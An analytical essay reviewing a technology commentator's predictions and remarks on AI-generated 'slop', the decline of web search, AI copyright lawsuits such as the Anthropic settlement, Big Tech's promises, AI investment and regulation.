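There is evidence that AI-generated content is appearing in large quantities. According to Dazed, the streaming service Deezer estimated in 2025 that over 28% of newly uploaded tracks were entirely AI-generated, up from 10% in January. Macao News cited a Guardian count that found nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos. Summify appears to report that about a fifth of what YouTube shows to a new account is AI-generated, but its sentence on the subject is garbled.

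Arthur's headlines on AI-generated content range from influential Chinese avatars (*Start Up No.2464*) to "academia's AI ghosts" (*Start Up No.2731*) and Meta's AI-made adverts going "screwy" for the brands that paid for them (*Start Up No.2708*).

He was forecasting how much of people's time the content would take up, though, and none of the figures measures that. In upload totals, for example, a song that nobody plays counts the same as a hit.

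He was also wrong, so far, to expect machines to make, test and adjust content by themselves. People do much of the adjusting. Michigan Public (2025) described Garilao, who makes AI cat videos and whose income jumped in May 2025 after he added characters from the "Italian brainrot" craze, such as a shark in Nike trainers. *From shrimp Jesus to erotic tractors* (2025) calls this sort of work a side hustle, which seems accurate.

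The claim that people would be "more and more happy" has held up less well. The Velvet Sundown is some evidence for it. The rock band, with two albums and four named members, drew millions of listeners on Spotify before reports emerged that it was a product of AI. But listeners who didn't know the music came from AI can hardly have been happy about that. A reporter for 404 Media found three-hour history videos on subjects such as medieval cures quite suitable for falling asleep to, but in the daytime it quickly became obvious that AI had made them. Merriam-Webster chose "slop", a usually disparaging name for AI-generated content, as its word of the year for 2025.

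People may also like slop more than their complaints suggest. Belshaw quotes Lessin on a man who thought Facebook's ranking must be broken because it had offered him a crass video. Lessin suspected the man would love the video, and only minded having to click on it and see himself as that sort of person. This would explain why slop gets billions of views even though so few people defend it.

By November 2026 Arthur was writing that "people like using" AI, and a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, supports him. The share of people who used generative AI every day rose from 16% to 28% in a year. But they mostly use it to research topics, get advice and answer questions. They like what they asked for, and we can't infer much from that about whether they like a feed full of videos that somebody else generated to catch their eye.

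The best evidence that people value human work more comes from fraudsters. Whoever released "Water Spring Mountain" wanted the name of a real band, even one that had been silent for ten years, and whoever was behind the Velvet Sundown had to make up a singer and guitarist. Listeners evidently still value the idea that a person made the music.

People prefer work made by a person, but there is much less sign that the person gets paid for it. 404 Media found the sleepy history videos drowning out the work of historians who spend weeks or months on research. Its journalist Jason Koebler told Michigan Public that the ability to find things on the internet had "already started to collapse", because an engagement algorithm decides what anyone sees. Arthur's cheerful reader expected people to return to trusted sources, but they have to be able to find those sources first.

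In 2022 Arthur was unsure whether AI-generated content would make people more hostile to one another. He thought it might speed up polarisation, or it might isolate people in private worlds where nothing disturbs them except an occasional annoyance to keep them scrolling. In 2024 he came across a pure example of such a world, an app called SocialAI where the user is the only human and has infinite bot followers. He still hoped this was not the future, because he liked the stubbornness of real people.

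A year later, in "Oh no: chatbots suffer from social warming too", he put more weight on polarisation. In the subtitle, he asks why we should leave politicking to humans when bots might do it "just the same". If they do, a network could become angrier without any more angry people on it, and counts of songs and videos can't show whether that is happening.

### What the forecast left out

The 2022 essay is about feeds and doesn't discuss search engines. Arthur was writing about search engines too by 2024, when he discussed iMore, and he has given them more attention since.

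The article he linked to in March 2026 about Google's AI-written headlines was by Sean Hollister of The Verge, who complained that Google had replaced some of the site's own headlines. One was about a Verge writer who tried an AI tool that promised to help people "cheat on everything" and found that it didn't help with anything. Google cut this to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which sounds almost like a recommendation. Hollister compared Google to a bookshop that rips the covers off its books and changes the titles.

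Arthur answered that the experiment was small only by Google's standards, and that news headlines were small by those standards too. He expected A/B tests, and if those measure clicks, a headline that reverses an article's meaning could easily win.

Eight months later he linked to an essay by Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker on the decline of search. Chatbots take material from websites and send few readers back, so people have less reason to publish anything new. Chayka fears an internet "both generated and traversed by bots". Reddit, a large store of human conversation, told shareholders that its visits from search had fallen by more than a million a week on average during October. It is moving towards requiring people to log in and is introducing AI-generated videos.

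This time Arthur wrote that what the web will look like in five years is anyone's guess, but that the change will be "definitely bigger than the difference between 2021 and now". That is a strong claim, since those years include ChatGPT and nearly everything he predicted in 2022.

In the same post he was delighted by a new setting in Apple's browser that might end cookie banners. After that, he wrote, the web only had to get rid of newsletter signups, video popups and popup chatbots. People who ask ChatGPT instead see none of these, which may be partly why fewer people are searching.

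## How does he treat AI companies' use of others' work, and their promises?

Chatbots have learned from websites, books, songs and films, so they can answer questions without sending anyone to a website. Arthur often mocks the companies that took this material. He has been less interested in whether they broke the law than in who has the power to refuse them and who gets the money.

### What the copyright dispute is about

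AI models learn from text, images, music and video, and collecting this training data involves copying it. Copyright normally gives the owner of a work control over copies, so rights holders argue that AI companies need permission and should pay. They also object to AI products that compete with their work. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it accused them of using its journalism "to build substitutive products without permission or payment", according to DW's *ChatGPT* (2023).

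American AI companies usually reply that training is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. The companies emphasise purpose, since a model that learns patterns from novels isn't a novel, while rights holders emphasise the effect on the market. In the European Union, companies can rely on an exception for data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The law article *Copyright and AI in the UK* criticises a British proposal for a similar system, partly because of problems with opting out.

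In June 2025, the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on legally obtained books was fair use, but that its acquisition of millions of pirated ones was not, as *Anthropic and Authors’ Guild settle copyright lawsuit* explains.

### Music and film

In May 2024 Sony Music wrote to more than 700 AI developers and streaming services, forbidding the developers to train on music by its artists, such as Beyoncé and Adele, and asking the streaming services to help prevent copying. Arthur wrote in *Start Up No.2224* that "this horse has long since bolted", judging by the number of AI music generators already available.

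He was probably right about those generators, and Sony's executives feared the same. But developers keep training new models and want new music for them. A letter also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know the owner objected, and under the European rules an opt-out can determine whether copying is legal. Sony meant the letter as a first step towards legal action. The next month it joined the other two major labels in suing Suno and Udio, two of the generators it had written to.

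Arthur was just as unexcited in September 2025, when Warner Bros sued the image generator Midjourney over pictures of characters such as Batman and Scooby-Doo. Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney that year. Warner called the company defiant, but Arthur suspected it was merely tired of lawsuits. He then said the new business plan for an AI startup is to create a project, hire lawyers, do something unknown and "perhaps profit, who knows?" It's a good joke about companies that treat lawsuits as a routine expense, but he didn't say whether Warner deserved to win.

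Arthur also wrote about Emily Portman, an English folk singer who found a ten-track album online that she had never made. It was apparently generated by AI trained on her songs. The credits named her as the copyright holder, which he found very odd because she would then get paid for the fake.

### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024, and a year later the company agreed to settle for $1.5bn. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls this the largest copyright settlement in US history. The deal offered about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025).

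Arthur linked to an Ars Technica article about Judge Alsup's hostile first reaction. Alsup thought the lawyers had rushed the deal and might force it "down the throat of authors". The lawyers had not finished the list of works or the claim form. He wanted owners to opt in, and a single objection from a co-owner would exclude a book. Arthur commented that requiring owners to opt in would greatly reduce the number who claim, "so a bigger payout for those who do."

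His arithmetic is right if the total stays fixed. Wolters Kluwer expected a quarter of the money to go to lawyers, which would leave $1.125bn, or $2,250 for each of 500,000 books. If owners claimed for only half the books, each claimed book would earn $4,500.

Arthur didn't address a bigger question in the article, which was whether Anthropic was paying too little, as critics thought. Alsup had certified a class of up to 7 million claimants, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for deliberate infringement, so in theory Anthropic could have owed more than $1 trillion. It was paying less than 1% of its $183bn valuation, and had just raised $13bn from investors.

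The trillion was never realistic, though, because no court could have collected it. The legal minimum is usually $750 a work, a quarter of what the authors were getting. Many of the 7 million would also have failed to qualify. According to London Freelance's *Authors due money from Anthropic ‘AI’*, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval later in September, and a further hearing for objections was to follow in 2026.

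Arthur didn't mention his own books here, or say whether he might have a claim.

In the same post, he doubted that payments from AI companies would reach writers. Le Monde had agreed to share a quarter of its AI licensing revenue with its journalists, and some other French publishers pay staff a few hundred euros a year. Arthur wrote that such sharing in the US was "about as out of reach as the Moon", because no American publisher large enough to get a worthwhile sum would pass it on, though he noted that French law assigns rights differently. If he is right, a victory for rights holders could leave many writers no better off.

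### Google and the publishers

Publishers have a different problem with Google, which uses their pages to write AI answers to searches. This is called grounding, and it can continue long after training has finished. A publisher could keep its pages out by leaving Google's search results altogether, but few can afford to.

Documents from an American competition case, which Press Gazette reported in May 2025, showed that Google had considered letting publishers refuse grounding and still appear in search. In slides from April 2024, a Google manager called this a "hard red line", and described changing nothing, and letting unhappy publishers leave the index, as "likely unstable". Google also knew how much publishers depended on it. In a 2019 experiment, it showed only a title, web address and video thumbnail for news articles, and traffic to the publishers fell by 45%.

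Arthur wrote that people could no longer believe Google had publishers' interests at heart: "If it could keep everyone on Google properties forever all the time, it would." The same reasoning appears in *Social Warming*. Google's best defence is that search has always shown bits of other people's pages and sent them visitors in return, but that defence is weaker when the answer on Google's page is all the user wanted. The judge later declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, the most drastic remedy the government had sought.

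A licence doesn't always solve the problem either. In September 2025 Arthur linked to an Atlantic article on the decline of dictionaries. Google had put definitions, and later AI-generated summaries, at the top of its search results, and Dictionary.com's traffic fell by about 40%. Google had licensed the definitions from Oxford, so Oxford was paid while Dictionary.com lost readers. Arthur called dictionaries "another industry flattened by search engines" and said the industry had no idea how to make the future work.

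### Whose side is he on?

Arthur came closest to taking a side in the wider dispute in May 2025, when the Trump administration reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, head of the US Copyright Office. Her office had just released a report on AI training. It concluded that some uses, such as research, might be fair, but that companies went too far when they used vast amounts of copyrighted work commercially to make competing material, especially if they had obtained it illegally. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked the firing to her refusal to approve Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works.

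Arthur wrote that "the most cynical take" was by then probably right. He evidently believed that Perlmutter had lost her job because of the report, though he didn't say whether he agreed with it. In September 2025 an appeals court let her return to work while she challenged the dismissal.

He judges these disputes case by case and usually sympathizes more with the people who made the work. But he doesn't argue in any of these comments that training on copyrighted work is always wrong, and that argument wouldn't be simple for him to make, since he admires some of the results. His old Free Our Data campaign doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned data that taxpayers had already paid for.

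### What the companies promised

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, promised in May 2024 that AI answers would be good for websites because people would search more often, giving Google more chances "to send valuable traffic to the web". Arthur instead questioned the answers' accuracy. He said Google was "delusional" if it thought it could provide accurate ones, since it hadn't managed this in its first 25 years and a language model wouldn't help.

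The best case for Reid is that a summary can introduce people to a subject they would otherwise have given up on, and she said Google was already seeing people dig deeper. Since then, Google's summaries have given false medical advice, which supports Arthur on accuracy, and Reddit's visits from search have fallen, which counts against Reid on traffic.

In September 2025 Google's lawyers told a court that "the open web is already in rapid decline". The company explained that it meant advertising on the open web, because money was moving to places such as internet-connected televisions. Arthur wrote "Yeah, no" and asked whether Google was seriously saying that total advertising had peaked, which it wasn't. He had a better point about the case itself, in which Google was trying to avoid a break-up of its advertising business. He argued that if advertising was leaving the open web for places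 that Google controlled, Google's monopoly was getting stronger.

Google also made promises about the climate. In September 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it intended to be the first major company to run on carbon-free energy around the clock. By July 2025 Google had moved its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030 from a prominent place on its website to the appendices of a report. "That pesky climate can just wait," Arthur wrote, "we need to churn out a few school essays first." Google said it was still committed to the goal, but had also admitted that the growth of AI was making it harder to reach.

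Google's difficulty comes from the total demand of its data centres, not from pupils' essays. Four months earlier, Arthur had linked to Andy Masley's argument that nobody needs to avoid ChatGPT for the sake of the climate. Masley assumed that a typical question used 3 watt-hours, and thought even this was probably too high. Arthur remarked that the figure was a lot lower than most people had been thinking. At that rate, a pupil who asked 20 questions for an essay would use 60 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for six hours.

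Arthur was gentler with the strangest of these claims. Jeanine Wright, chief executive of the podcast company Inception Point AI, said in September 2025 that "in the near future half the people on the planet will be AI". Arthur took this to mean people would deal with AI as often as with one another. He wrote "Sure", but added that people would get much more from dealing with humans, and that he didn't want to listen to AI podcasts.

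The business case for such podcasts is stronger than the prediction. Wright's company could make an episode for $1 or less and cover that cost with about 20 listeners. Its 5,000 shows had drawn 10 million downloads in two years, an average of only 2,000 each, but at that cost they don't need many. As for Arthur's milder version of the claim, the Reuters Institute's six-country survey found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 34% to 51% in the following year. That is fast growth, but someone who asks a chatbot a question once a week still deals mostly with people.

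He can also be impressed by an AI company's claims. Google DeepMind announced that month that a new AI method would help astronomers detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, by steadying their instruments. It had tested the method at an observatory in Louisiana. Arthur preferred to call it machine learning, which he considered "a much more reliable form of AI" with the potential to make a huge difference. The distinction isn't quite that clear, because the method uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and developers also train chatbots that way. Still, this promise was easier to check than Wright's, because astronomers can measure whether an instrument has become steadier.

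### Superintelligence and the money

Arthur seems to have written little about artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at nearly any mental task. It is hard to find his views on the best-known forecasts, which come from Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

Arthur linked to a Financial Times story from the end of August 2025 about Meta's pursuit of "personal superintelligence", an AI more capable than any human that would work for each user. The story reported that several of Mark Zuckerberg's expensive new AI researchers had left within weeks, and that one had completed the paperwork but never turned up for his first day. Meta replied that it was concentrating on delivering superintelligence. "That's a lot of money not quite taken up," Arthur wrote. His joke is about salaries and doesn't show whether he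 thinks Meta can reach its goal. A few early departures are also little evidence of whether it can.

In September 2025, Arthur passed on a reassuring comparison from The Economist, which estimated that American AI firms had invested 3-4% of US GDP over four years, whereas British railway investment in the 1840s came to 15-20%. He concluded that, "on this reading", venture capitalists and their backers would suffer most in a crash.

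That doesn't quite match the extract, in which almost half of the next $2.9 trillion for data centres is forecast to come from the tech giants' own cash, with insurers and pension schemes among the other investors. According to the extract, shares also made up about 30% of American households' wealth, more than at the height of the dot-com boom. A crash could therefore hurt many people who had never heard of the startups.

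The spending has continued, and an article in one of Arthur's November 2026 posts put the expected capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $1.842 trillion for 2026 and 2027 combined. To earn that back, they need customers to keep paying for AI. In the next post, Arthur discussed the British finance company Revolut, which had cut its AI coding costs by about 90% by running a model called GLM on chips it had rented or bought, instead of relying on services such as Claude. He thought any company serious about AI would surely do the same, for security and price. If many do, the companies that sell access to their models will find it harder to justify their spending, though Arthur didn't draw that conclusion.

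### Danger and regulation

Arthur has said little about catastrophic risk. The best evidence of his view is his comment on a piece in which Jaron Lanier complained about Silicon Valley's talk of doom. Lanier cited Anthropic, which, in its filing to go public, had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks" from its models. Lanier compared such warnings with the grandiose talk that he blamed for putting Americans off virtual reality. Arthur replied that virtual reality had failed because the equipment was bad. He called the AI forecasts discouraging but didn't say whether they were true.

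Arthur linked to Jasmine Sun's account of meeting an AI researcher in Shenzhen, who told her that he and his colleagues "don't think about risks at all". Arthur called it a "very interesting perspective" but didn't say whether he found the attitude alarming or refreshing.

He writes more about regulation, mostly of present harms. When China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, Arthur found it strange that the Chinese Communist Party cared more about copyright and fraud than the US Republican Party did. He was less surprised by its interest in "misinformation" (his quotation marks). The same month, after reading about fake videos in which real doctors seemed to sell useless remedies, he asked whether criminal penalties would make a difference.

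But he doesn't assume that a new rule will work. That September he also called one set of proposed additions to Britain's Online Safety Act "just another bad one". He wrote that regulating the internet was incredibly hard, "harder, arguably, than regulating people."

He was much surer about companies trying to choose their own regulators. In August 2025 Meta set up a super PAC to support its AI interests in California. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on political advertising but can't give it to candidates. Other companies and rich donors were putting more than $100m into a separate group. Campaign finance experts told The Verge that companies very rarely create their own super PACs, and because Zuckerberg controls Meta, this one was in effect his.

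Arthur sarcastically began to say that there was surely an innocent explanation, then broke off to quote Meta's reply. The company planned to spend tens of millions of dollars and hadn't worked out who would choose the candidates. "Fine, so it's Meta putting its fingers on the political scales," he concluded. The spending was legal, and other companies were also paying for political influence. But Meta also hadn't decided whether to promote its candidates on its own social networks, an advantage few other donors could buy.
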